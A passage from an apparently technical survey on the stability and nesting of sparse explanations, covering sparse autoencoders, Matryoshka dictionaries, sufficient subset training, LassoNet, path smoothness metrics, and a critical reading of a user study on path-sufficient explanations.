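Some of the mismatch comes from chance, because two runs with different random starting weights can also learn different latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains autoencoders from three random starts at each of k = 64, 128 and 256. With several runs per setting, one can compare the differences between settings with the differences between runs at the same setting.

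Allowing too few active latents can also systematically make latents mix correlated directions, as *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates. The paper uses artificial activations generated from known directions, so it can check whether an autoencoder finds them. Its smallest test has five directions at right angles to one another. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average, and the first direction tends to occur together with each of the others. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents learns all five directions exactly. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four directions each include some of the first, even if training starts from the correct dictionary. If the first direction instead tends to be absent when the others are present, those latents include a negative component of it.

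The latent that gives the lowest squared error for a direction can depend on how many latents may be active. Suppose direction A is present in 80% of the cases where direction B is present, both at strength 1. If only B's latent may be active and it points purely along B, it misses A in 80% of these cases, for an average squared error of 0.8. If it represents B plus 0.8 of A, the average error falls to 0.16. If two latents may be active, one purely for A and one purely for B reconstruct every case exactly. The mixed latent then does worse, because it adds some of A even when A is absent, and A's own latent cannot be negative to cancel it.

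In a larger test with 50 directions, of which 11 are present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 5, 11 and 18 active latents. At 11, the autoencoder found the true directions. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was at least partly wrong. The autoencoder trained at 5 still had a lower squared error (2.73) than the true dictionary limited to five active latents (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the number of active latents is set below the true number of directions present, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so a better optimiser would not help.

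Autoencoders whose setting started at 20 and moved to the correct value of 11 during training still learned the right directions, while those that started at 2 and ended at 11 kept many wrong ones. A sweep from dense to sparse can therefore end at a different solution than a sweep from sparse to dense, as with warm-started masks.

For real language models, nobody knows the true directions or how many are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore used two indirect signs on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They measured how well a few latents could classify text on more than 100 tasks, and how much the dictionary's directions overlapped, since overlap in the artificial data was smallest at the correct setting. Classification was best at around 200 active latents, just above the point where overlap rose sharply. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100 active latents.

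The evidence is weaker for real models than for artificial data. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range, so it could rule out very low settings but not identify the best one. In another layer, at 750 active latents, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, so there may be no single setting that suits every latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested JumpReLU autoencoders, which use a penalty and learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. In the artificial data, the number of active latents stayed close to the correct 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths, so one can change the penalty considerably with little effect on the count.

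When a dictionary is retrained at each penalty setting, its explanations need not change gradually, and a sparser explanation need not be a subset of a denser one. Even if a latent in the sparser dictionary has an obvious match in the denser one, one of the two may represent a mixture of concepts and the other a single concept.

### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested dictionaries of different sizes, not nested explanations at different sparsity settings.

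The paper addresses a problem called feature absorption. The researchers trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a new latent for that name had replaced it there. The "Lily" latent can include the female direction, so only one latent needs to be active instead of two. But someone reading the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as female.

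A Matryoshka autoencoder puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several prefixes of the dictionary at once. For Gemma-2-2b, the prefixes were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, plus the full 65,536. With x̂_m for the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, the main training loss is

Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the prefix lengths m.

The early latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, so they need to cover general concepts without gaps, while later latents can specialise.

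The autoencoder selects active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses the selected latents that fall inside it. For any one input, the active latents of a shorter prefix are therefore also active in every longer prefix, with the same values. These explanations are nested, but their sizes span a narrow range. In a test with a dictionary of 36,864 latents, the average number of active latents rose only from 22 in the first 2,304 to 32 in the full dictionary.

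Going beyond that range requires retraining. Bussmann and colleagues trained five separate Matryoshka autoencoders, averaging 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 active latents. The method does not link the latents of one autoencoder to those of the next.

At 40 active latents, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder with the BatchTopK rule, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs. The Matryoshka version explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results for the same layer suggest that 40 is too few, so both autoencoders may still mix correlated concepts.

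As with nested series of features, the result depends on how much weight each dictionary size gets. When Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the full dictionary, Gemma's predictions from the reconstructed activations became about as good as with the standard autoencoder, but absorption got worse. On models trained to play chess and Othello, the Matryoshka version had no clear advantage. Most of the evidence for better latents comes from automated measures, and Bussmann and colleagues say it would be valuable to study how well people can interpret the latents.

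### Networks that give their own explanations

Finding the smallest sufficient set for a trained network is intractable, so Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a classifier to output a small sufficient set with each prediction. They call this sufficient subset training. For every training input x, it works as follows:

1. The network returns its class probabilities, along with a value between 0 and 1 for each input feature.
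2. The features with values of at least τ form the explanation S.
3. The program keeps the features in S, replaces all the others and runs the network again.
4. It updates the network to reduce a loss with three terms.

The loss is

L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card.

The first term measures the error of the original prediction, and the second measures how far the masked input is from being classified the same way. The third is the L1 norm of the feature values. Without it, the network could always return the whole input, which is trivially sufficient. λ is the weight on sufficiency, and ξ is the sparsity penalty.

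The replacement values in step 3 determine what kind of sufficiency the network learns. They can be a fixed baseline, random draws from a distribution, or values chosen by an adversarial attack, which searches nearby values for ones that would change the class. The attack approximates the strict definition of sufficiency near the input.

The size term affects the number of features only indirectly. With τ = 0.5, lowering ten values from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the L1 norm by 3 but leaves all ten features in the explanation. Lowering them further to 0.49 has little effect on the network but removes all ten at once. So even if the values changed continuously with ξ, the explanation could change abruptly.

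Raising ξ also changes the classifier, because both outputs share the same hidden layers. The network can reduce the size term by finding a smaller explanation of the same behaviour or by relying on fewer features. When two networks trained with different values of ξ produce explanations of different sizes for the same photograph, we cannot tell from the explanations alone which of these happened. The networks may also assign the photograph to different classes. Each explanation would then support a different class, because L_faith compares the masked prediction with the network's own original prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

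Sufficient subset training therefore does not guarantee that explanations change continuously or stay nested as ξ changes. Within a single trained network, raising τ gives nested sets, but training tests sufficiency at only one τ. Even at that τ, sufficiency is only one term in the loss and can be sacrificed to improve the others, so an explanation of a new input may fail to preserve the predicted class. Bassan and colleagues report that the method produces concise, faithful explanations much more efficiently than searching for them after training, with comparable predictive performance.

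### Following the path while training

One can also train along the path, using each solution as the start for the next. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, do this for networks that select a few input features for all inputs together. Their network adds a linear part to an ordinary neural network g:

f(x) = θᵀx + g(x).

Each feature j has one weight θ_j in the linear part and several weights W_jk into the first hidden layer. Training minimises the prediction loss L plus λ‖θ‖₁, subject to

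|W_jk| ≤ M·|θ_j| for every hidden unit k.

If θ_j is zero, all the weights W_jk must be zero, so the network does not use feature j at all. M limits how much the network can use a feature nonlinearly. With M = 0, the method is the lasso.

LassoNet first trains a network with all the features. It then repeatedly multiplies the penalty λ by a number slightly above 1 and continues training from the current weights, until no features remain. Lemhadri and colleagues found that networks generalised better when training started dense than when it started sparse, because sparse starts got stuck in poor local minima. In one test, they added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real features of a housing dataset. The test error was lowest with 13 features selected, of which 12 were real.

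In experiments by Lemhadri and colleagues, consecutive networks on the path usually made similar predictions, which they give as the reason for the method's speed. This does not guarantee that the path is continuous. The path can also depend on the first λ. *FastCPH* (2022), which adapts LassoNet to predict survival times, warns that features drop out too quickly if this value is too large.

LassoNet does not guarantee nesting either. A feature that has dropped out has zero weights, but the loss may still fall if they move away from zero. It follows from the objective that the feature comes back when

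|∂L/∂θ_j| + M·Σ_k |∂L/∂W_jk| > λ.

Raising λ makes this harder, but removing a correlated feature can increase the left-hand side by more. In the three-feature lasso regression, for example, x₃ leaves and then returns as λ rises.

Lemhadri and colleagues also retrain the network from scratch on the selected features before measuring its accuracy. Like LIME's refit, this corrects the bias from the penalty, but the retrained weights may not resemble those of the neighbouring networks on the path.

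Multiobjective continuation follows the path more systematically by treating the loss and the L1 norm as separate objectives. It looks for Pareto optimal solutions, where neither objective can improve without making the other worse. *On the Treatment of Optimization Problems with L1 Penalty Terms* (2020) applies this approach to L1 penalties, and *Multiobjective Optimization of Non-Smooth PDE-Constrained Problems* (2023) describes its two alternating steps. A predictor step moves a short distance along the tangent to the set of candidate solutions, and a corrector step then uses a local solver to return to that set.

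This can reach solutions that a penalty misses, as it missed the eight-pixel explanation C. Minimising F + λG finds every Pareto optimal solution only if both objectives are convex, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex.

Continuation comes closest to guaranteeing that solutions change continuously with the penalty, because it looks for each new solution near the last one. The guarantee holds only along a connected piece of the solution set, and that piece may consist of local optima. *On the structure of regularization paths for piecewise differentiable regularization terms* (2021) has results suggesting that such paths are generally piecewise smooth, so they can have corners where features enter or leave. The sets of selected features need not be nested. For linear regression with an L1 penalty, continuation would trace the ordinary lasso path, including the point where x₃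 leaves.

The explanation for a single input can change abruptly even when the network changes continuously. A tiny change in the weights can reverse the ranking of two explanations, just as a tiny change in λ did for A and B, while barely changing the network's predictions.

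## How smoothness is measured, and whether it helps people

Published comparisons of explanation paths use three scores. A path that jumps can score perfectly on all three, so distinguishing a jump from a steep slope requires a separate test.

### Scoring a path

Number the explanations on a path from the weakest penalty to the strongest, and write S_i for the support of the i-th. Luss and Dhurandhar (2024), in *When Stability Meets Sufficiency*, the published version of their paper on the path-sufficient method, argue that explanations should be stable as well as sufficient. To compare paths they use feature consistency, the share of an explanation's features that the previous one also used:

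FC_i = |S_i ∩ S_{i−1}| / |S_i|.

Their second score, prediction consistency, checks sufficiency. Over n inputs it is

PC_i = (number of inputs whose i-th explanation, used alone, gets the original class) / n.

Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, weight each feature by its size. For a sparser explanation e and a denser one e′, their similarity is

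Σ |e_j| over the features j in the support of e′, divided by Σ |e_j| over all features.

Suppose the sparser explanation gives one old feature a value of 0.97 and three new features 0.01 each. Its feature consistency, which counts all features equally, is 25%, but its similarity, which weights them by value, is 97%. Similarity suits a reader who looks mainly at the largest values, but feature consistency is more suitable if the reader sees only a list of words.

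Feature consistency and similarity are both 100% if and only if the sparser support lies inside the denser one. Neither score depends on how much the shared features' values change. In one path-sufficient series for a loan applicant, the age of the oldest credit account fell from 207 months to 165.5 over four steps, then to 11.3 in the fifth. That last drop doesn't affect either score because the account's age stays in the support. A program that returned the whole input at every penalty would score 100% on all three measures.

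Plain overlap also ignores how similar features are, so feature consistency falls as much when a mask moves from one super-pixel to the next as when it moves from an eye to the mouth. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, note that correlation can make selection methods return very different feature sets from run to run, and that wrongly selecting a feature closely correlated with a true one may matter less than selecting an unrelated one. Bommert, Rahnenführer and Lang (2021), in *Employing an Adjusted Stability Measure for Multi-Criteria Model Fitting*, tune models for both accuracy and a stability score that accounts for similar features. For explanations, I think the adjustment for similarity should depend on whether the classifier treats two features alike, since two words can be correlated in the data but push the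 classifier in opposite directions.

### A jump or a coarse grid

Suppose two neighbouring explanations on a path differ a lot. To find out whether the path jumps between them:

1. Measure the distance between the two explanations' values, for example the sum of the absolute differences.
2. Solve the problem again at a penalty halfway between the two. If the penalties span several powers of ten, take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.
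3. Measure the change across each half, and keep the half with the larger change.
4. Repeat from step 2.

When the interval between two penalty values is halved repeatedly, the change in the explanation across each interval shrinks towards zero if the path is continuous. At each halving, the larger of the two new changes is at least half the original change, because the two must add up to at least the original. If the path has a jump, the change across the interval containing it levels off at the size of the jump.

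Two earlier examples show the difference: the lasso path on which x₁ and x₂ replace x₃, and the switch between mask A (12 pixels) and mask B (4 pixels) as the preferred explanation at λ = 0.03.

| Halvings | Lasso, from λ = 0.1 to 0.9 | Masks A and B, from λ = 0.02 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 16 |

Before any halving, both pairs of explanations have a feature consistency of zero. Only the masks jump.

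A test of smoothness must compare coefficient values, because the set of selected features always changes by whole features. On the lasso path, x₃ joins x₁ and x₂ as the penalty λ rises from 0.13 to 0.15. Feature consistency between the two explanations is 67%, and it stays at 67% however narrow the interval around the point where x₃ enters. Weighted similarity is 99.5% and approaches 100% as the interval narrows, because x₃ enters with a coefficient near zero.

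A solver that starts from random values adds noise, which can look like a jump. Suppose that half of all starting points lead to A and half to B, whatever the penalty. Single runs at two neighbouring penalties then differ by 16 half the time, even though the penalty has no effect. To separate the two, run several seeds at each end of the interval and compute two averages:

- D_same, the distance between two runs at the same penalty with different seeds;
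- D_diff, the distance between a run at one end and a run at the other, again with different seeds.

In this example both are 8. If D_diff falls to the level of D_same as the interval narrows, the remaining difference is only noise. If it levels off above D_same, the penalty is causing a jump in at least some runs. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the weight on the loss and, for LIME, the altered copies.

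Halving the interval in λ ten times narrows it about a thousandfold and adds only ten new penalties. With five seeds, the test takes 50 solves plus those at the original endpoints. No finite number of halvings can prove that a path is continuous, and solver error eventually exceeds the effect of such a small change in λ. But a reader choosing among penalties won't care whether an explanation changes completely at one value of λ or over a thousandth of the range.

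### What chance would score

A feature consistency of 60% might be good or bad, depending on how many features there were to choose from. If an explanation picked its features at random from d candidates, its expected feature consistency would be

|S_{i−1}| / d,

the previous explanation's size divided by the number of features. The size of the new explanation cancels out. In Bensmail's study of gene panels, where each panel has 50 of 1,000 genes, chance is 5%, far below the overlap of about 68% between the two ends of the penalty range.

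Chance is therefore highest at the dense end of a path, where the previous explanation covers most of the input. One can correct for it with

(FC_i − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for random choices and 100% for a nested step.

Prediction consistency needs a baseline too, because a classifier assigns a class even to a blank input. The natural baseline is the share of inputs that belong to that class. With eight equally common classes, it would be 12.5%.

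### Faces and newsgroup posts

Luss and Dhurandhar compared three kinds of path at four settings each. For LIME, they fitted the surrogate with an elastic net, which adds an L2 penalty to the lasso's L1 penalty, and varied the sparsity setting. For pertinent positives, they solved a separate problem at each value of β. The third was their own path-sufficient method. On 95 photographs of faces, where the features are super-pixels and the classifier has eight classes, the averages were:

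| Faces | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: features | 161.7 | 68.4 | 21.1 | 5.6 |
| LIME: feature consistency | – | 97.8% | 85.4% | 95.0% |
| LIME: prediction consistency | 52.1% | 47.9% | 38.3% | 26.6% |
| Pertinent positives: features | 44.9 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 21.5 |
| Pertinent positives: feature consistency | – | 62.2% | 57.1% | 47.9% |
| Path-sufficient: features | 149.4 | 68.8 | 27.8 | 23.5 |

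The instability is clearest in the last two steps for pertinent positives. The average size barely changes, from 24.0 to 22.7 to 21.5 super-pixels, but about half of the super-pixels in the final explanation are new. A plot of the sizes alone would not show this change.

LIME's scores look much better than those of pertinent positives, but chance may account for much of the first. LIME's densest explanations averaged 161.7 super-pixels, so the photographs had at least that many on average. If they had 165, random choices would score 98% at the next setting, about the same as LIME. If they had 200, the scores corrected for chance would be roughly 89%, 78% and 94% for LIME and 51%, 51% and 41% for pertinent positives. On that assumption, the fall from 62.2% to 57.1% for pertinent positives comes entirely from the lower chance level, but the later fall to 47.9% does not. LIME still does better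 at every step, though most of its explanations of the faces are not sufficient.

On 64 newsgroup posts, where the features are words, the same comparison gave:

| Newsgroup posts | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: features | 36.3 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| LIME: feature consistency | – | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| LIME: prediction consistency | 95.5% | 95.5% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
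| Pertinent positives: features | 44.6 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Pertinent positives: feature consistency | – | 100% | 48.7% | 64.8% |
| Path-sufficient: features | 44.6 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 7.3 |

LIME's word explanations are almost perfectly nested. This fits the earlier result that the lasso path is nested when a surrogate's masks treat all features alike and there are enough altered copies. Luss and Dhurandhar think LIME is less consistent on faces because faces are harder to classify. Another possible explanation is the number of features. A photograph has several times as many super-pixels as a post has words, and a surrogate with more features needs more copies to identify which ones matter.

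Pertinent positives grew from 3.6 words to 6.8 as the penalty rose over the last three settings. This growth lowers feature consistency even if no words are dropped. An explanation that grew from 3.6 words to 6.0 and kept all the original words would score only 60%, so the observed 48.7% is closer to the maximum than it looks. The averages suggest that about 2.9 of the 3.6 words were kept, or roughly 80%, and about 4.4 of the 6.0 at the next setting, or 73%. Dividing the overlap by the number of words in the shorter explanation would separate the effect of adding words from that of replacing them.

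The 100% at the second setting is not good evidence that the pertinent positives were stable, because if the first explanation was the whole post, any explanation after it would score 100%. Two details suggest that it was. The first explanations of the two sufficient methods have the same average size (44.6) and standard error (0.9), though their objectives differ, and the 100% does not vary at all across 64 posts. However, in the post about amplifiers, the first path-sufficient explanation has 38 words and leaves out seven that the pertinent positive uses, so it was not the whole post. The comparison may have used weaker penalties than this example did.

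The path-sufficient method necessarily scores 100% on both measures, at every setting and on both datasets, because it forbids new features and accepts only explanations that keep the class. The prediction consistency of pertinent positives is also guaranteed to be 100% throughout. These scores confirm that the programs work as designed, but they are not evidence that the explanations are better.

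The sizes are more informative, since nothing fixes them in advance. On faces, the two sufficient methods ended with explanations of similar size, 23.5 and 21.5 super-pixels. On the posts, the path-sufficient series ended at 7.3 words, while separately tuned pertinent positives had already found sufficient sets averaging 3.6 words under a weaker penalty. So nesting may have doubled the size of the smallest explanation, or a person may need the extra words to make sense of the other three or four, and the tables don't show which.

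### When λ is retuned for every size

Plumb and colleagues did measure something that their method does not guarantee. They train a network to place data points on a two-dimensional map, where the points form visible groups, and then explain how one group differs from another. An explanation is a shift δ, a list of amounts to add to the features of one group so that the network places it where the other group lies. They find it by minimising

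‖r(x̄ + δ) − r̄′‖² + λ‖δ‖₁,

where r is the network, x̄ is the first group's average and r̄′ is the second group's average position on the map. One set of shifts has to serve all the groups, so the shift from group 1 to group 3 must equal the shift from 1 to 2 plus the shift from 2 to 3.

An explanation with k features keeps the k largest entries of δ. For each k, λ is chosen again to move as many points as possible into the target group. As a result, the two-feature explanation could use features A and B while the one-feature explanation uses feature C. The similarity score was devised to check whether this happens.

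They tested the method on four datasets: iris flowers, Boston housing, heart disease, and gene activity in single cells. They found it "fairly consistent at picking a subset" of the current features when they asked for a sparser explanation. Each size had its own run, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from variation between runs rather than from the change in size. Chance also raises the scores on the smallest dataset, iris. It has four features, so random choices would score 75% when going from three features to two and 50% when going from two to one.

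That result is much better than the one for pertinent positives. The shifts describe averages over many points, all pairs of groups share the same shifts, and the score gives little weight to small features. Any of these differences could explain the better result by hiding or preventing a swap.

Plumb and colleagues also ran a baseline that subtracts one group's average from the other's and keeps the k largest differences. The ranking is the same for every k, so smaller explanations are always contained in larger ones and similarity is always 100%. The baseline's explanations were nevertheless worse than those from their own method on both artificial data and the cell data. In the artificial data, features x₁ and x₂ determined the groups, and x₄ was a slightly noisy copy of x₁. For the shift from group 0 to group 1, the baseline gave −1.02 to x₁ and −1.03 to x₄. If limited to one feature,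 it would keep x₄, which plays no part in creating the groups. Their own method gave −1.09 to x₁ and nothing to x₄. On the cell data, the baseline's 250 largest differences no longer reliably moved one group onto another, while a 250-gene explanation from their method did.

### A user study with ten digits

Luss and Dhurandhar ran a user study to test whether a smooth path helps people. They sent a survey to about 50 people with quantitative backgrounds, and 37 replied. The survey used ten images of handwritten digits and two neural networks, one 99.9% accurate and the other 60.2%. For each image, respondents saw the two networks' explanations side by side and answered a question such as which network had predicted a 6 and which a 5. They could also answer that they could not tell.

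Each respondent answered three questions about every digit, one with LIME, one with a single pertinent positive and one with a path-sufficient series, in random order. The survey described the three kinds of explanation in advance and labelled each one. Respondents were right 58.9% of the time with the path-sufficient series, 43.5% with LIME and 41.1% with pertinent positives. The series' advantage was statistically significant over both LIME (p = 0.002) and pertinent positives (p = 0.004).

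"Cannot tell" counted as not correct, so LIME and pertinent positives could score below 50% without misleading people. Most of the "cannot tell" answers came on LIME questions. If everyone had been forced to guess, half of these answers would have been right on average. LIME would then have caught up with the series if its rate of "cannot tell" answers was about 31 percentage points higher. Luss and Dhurandhar reply that an explanation that teaches the user nothing is, in practice, as bad as a wrong one. That's fair for someone who has to act on the explanation, but this scoring means the results partly reflect how confident people were.

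Respondents could also have answered some questions correctly without understanding the networks. For one image of a 3, neither sufficient method could find a minimally sufficient set for the inaccurate network. A respondent who guessed that the methods had failed on the less accurate network would have been right without learning how either network recognises a 3. This could have given both sufficient methods an advantage over LIME, though it doesn't obviously favour the series over the single pertinent positive.

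The task depends on the two networks' explanations looking different. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* uses "consistency" for a related requirement, that explanations for different classes be distinct. None of the three path scores measures distinctness, so a path could be perfectly nested and sufficient for both networks and still leave respondents unable to tell a 5 from a 6.

The bigger problem is that the survey compared a single pertinent positive with a whole path-sufficient series, which has five images in the paper's other digit experiments. No respondent saw several separately tuned pertinent positives. The series may have helped because it changed smoothly, because several images contain more information than one, or because its last image is a better explanation than the pertinent positive. One respondent, who scored 8 out of 10 with the series and 6 out of 10 with pertinent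 positives, said he generally went straight to the series' last image.

### More information and stated preferences

At the end of the survey, respondents chose the type of explanation they found most useful. The percentages correspond to 15 people choosing the series, 13 choosing pertinent positives and 9 choosing LIME. The table shows each group's share of correct answers.

| Preferred type | People | LIME questions | Pertinent-positive questions | Path-sufficient questions |
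|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 9 | 47.8% | 32.2% | 42.2% |
| Pertinent positives | 13 | 43.8% | 41.5% | 60.0% |
| Path-sufficient | 15 | 40.7% | 46.0% | 68.0% |

Luss and Dhurandhar conclude that the extra information in the series improved understanding and did not overwhelm people. That looks right for 28 of the 37 people, but the nine who preferred LIME did slightly worse with the series than with LIME. People were also grouped by the preference they gave after answering the questions, so those who found the series easy to use would both score well on it and choose it. A preference shared by 15 of the 37 is also close to the roughly 12 expected if people chose at random.

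The explanations people prefer may not be the ones that help them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment on matching submitted papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions.

Extra information can also do harm. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants predicted the moves of a program playing a game. They saw either no explanation, maps of what the program attended to, bars showing the rewards it expected, or both the maps and the bars. At three of the decision points, people who saw both predicted worst and people who saw no explanation predicted best. At every decision point, seeing both explanations together added more time than the sum of what each added alone. Some people who saw both tried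 to use all the information at once, while people without explanations used simple rules, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy.

This makes it less likely that an arbitrary set of five images would have helped as much as the path-sufficient series did. Readers have to combine the different kinds of information in maps and bars, whereas the images in a nested series repeat one another, so each new image adds little to read. Five separately tuned explanations would be closer to the maps and bars, because readers would have to work out how they fit together. This is a reason to expect smoothness to help, but neither experiment tested whether it does.

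Showing the explanations one at a time might reduce the burden further. *Mediators* (2022) argues that explanations should be sufficient and concise, because people explaining things to each other pick out only the most relevant causes. It proposes explaining models through conversation, with the amount of detail adjusted to the listener and the task. Nesting would matter more in a conversation than in a survey that shows the whole series, because someone who asks for more detail expects the first answer to still hold, and a separately tuned explanation could replace that answer instead of adding to it.

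Automatic scores can't measure how much detail is enough for a person. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) studies how much explanation language models need when they answer questions that take several steps. It defines an explanation as sufficient if it can justify the correct answer, which is a different standard from keeping the model's original prediction. Either standard can show how far one can shorten an explanation before it stops working for a model, but a person may stop understanding it well before that.

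A direct test of smoothness would show one group the path-sufficient series and another group five separately tuned pertinent positives of about the same sizes. A third group would see only the last image of the series, to measure how much of the benefit comes from the endpoint. Each group would need about 50 people, based on a standard power calculation that assumes each person answers ten questions and smoothness accounts for half of the 17.8-point gap between the series and the single pertinent positive. The groups would need to be larger if people differ much in ability. The test should also include some digits for which the separately tuned explanations are already nested. If nesting is what matters, the two series should help about equally on those digits.
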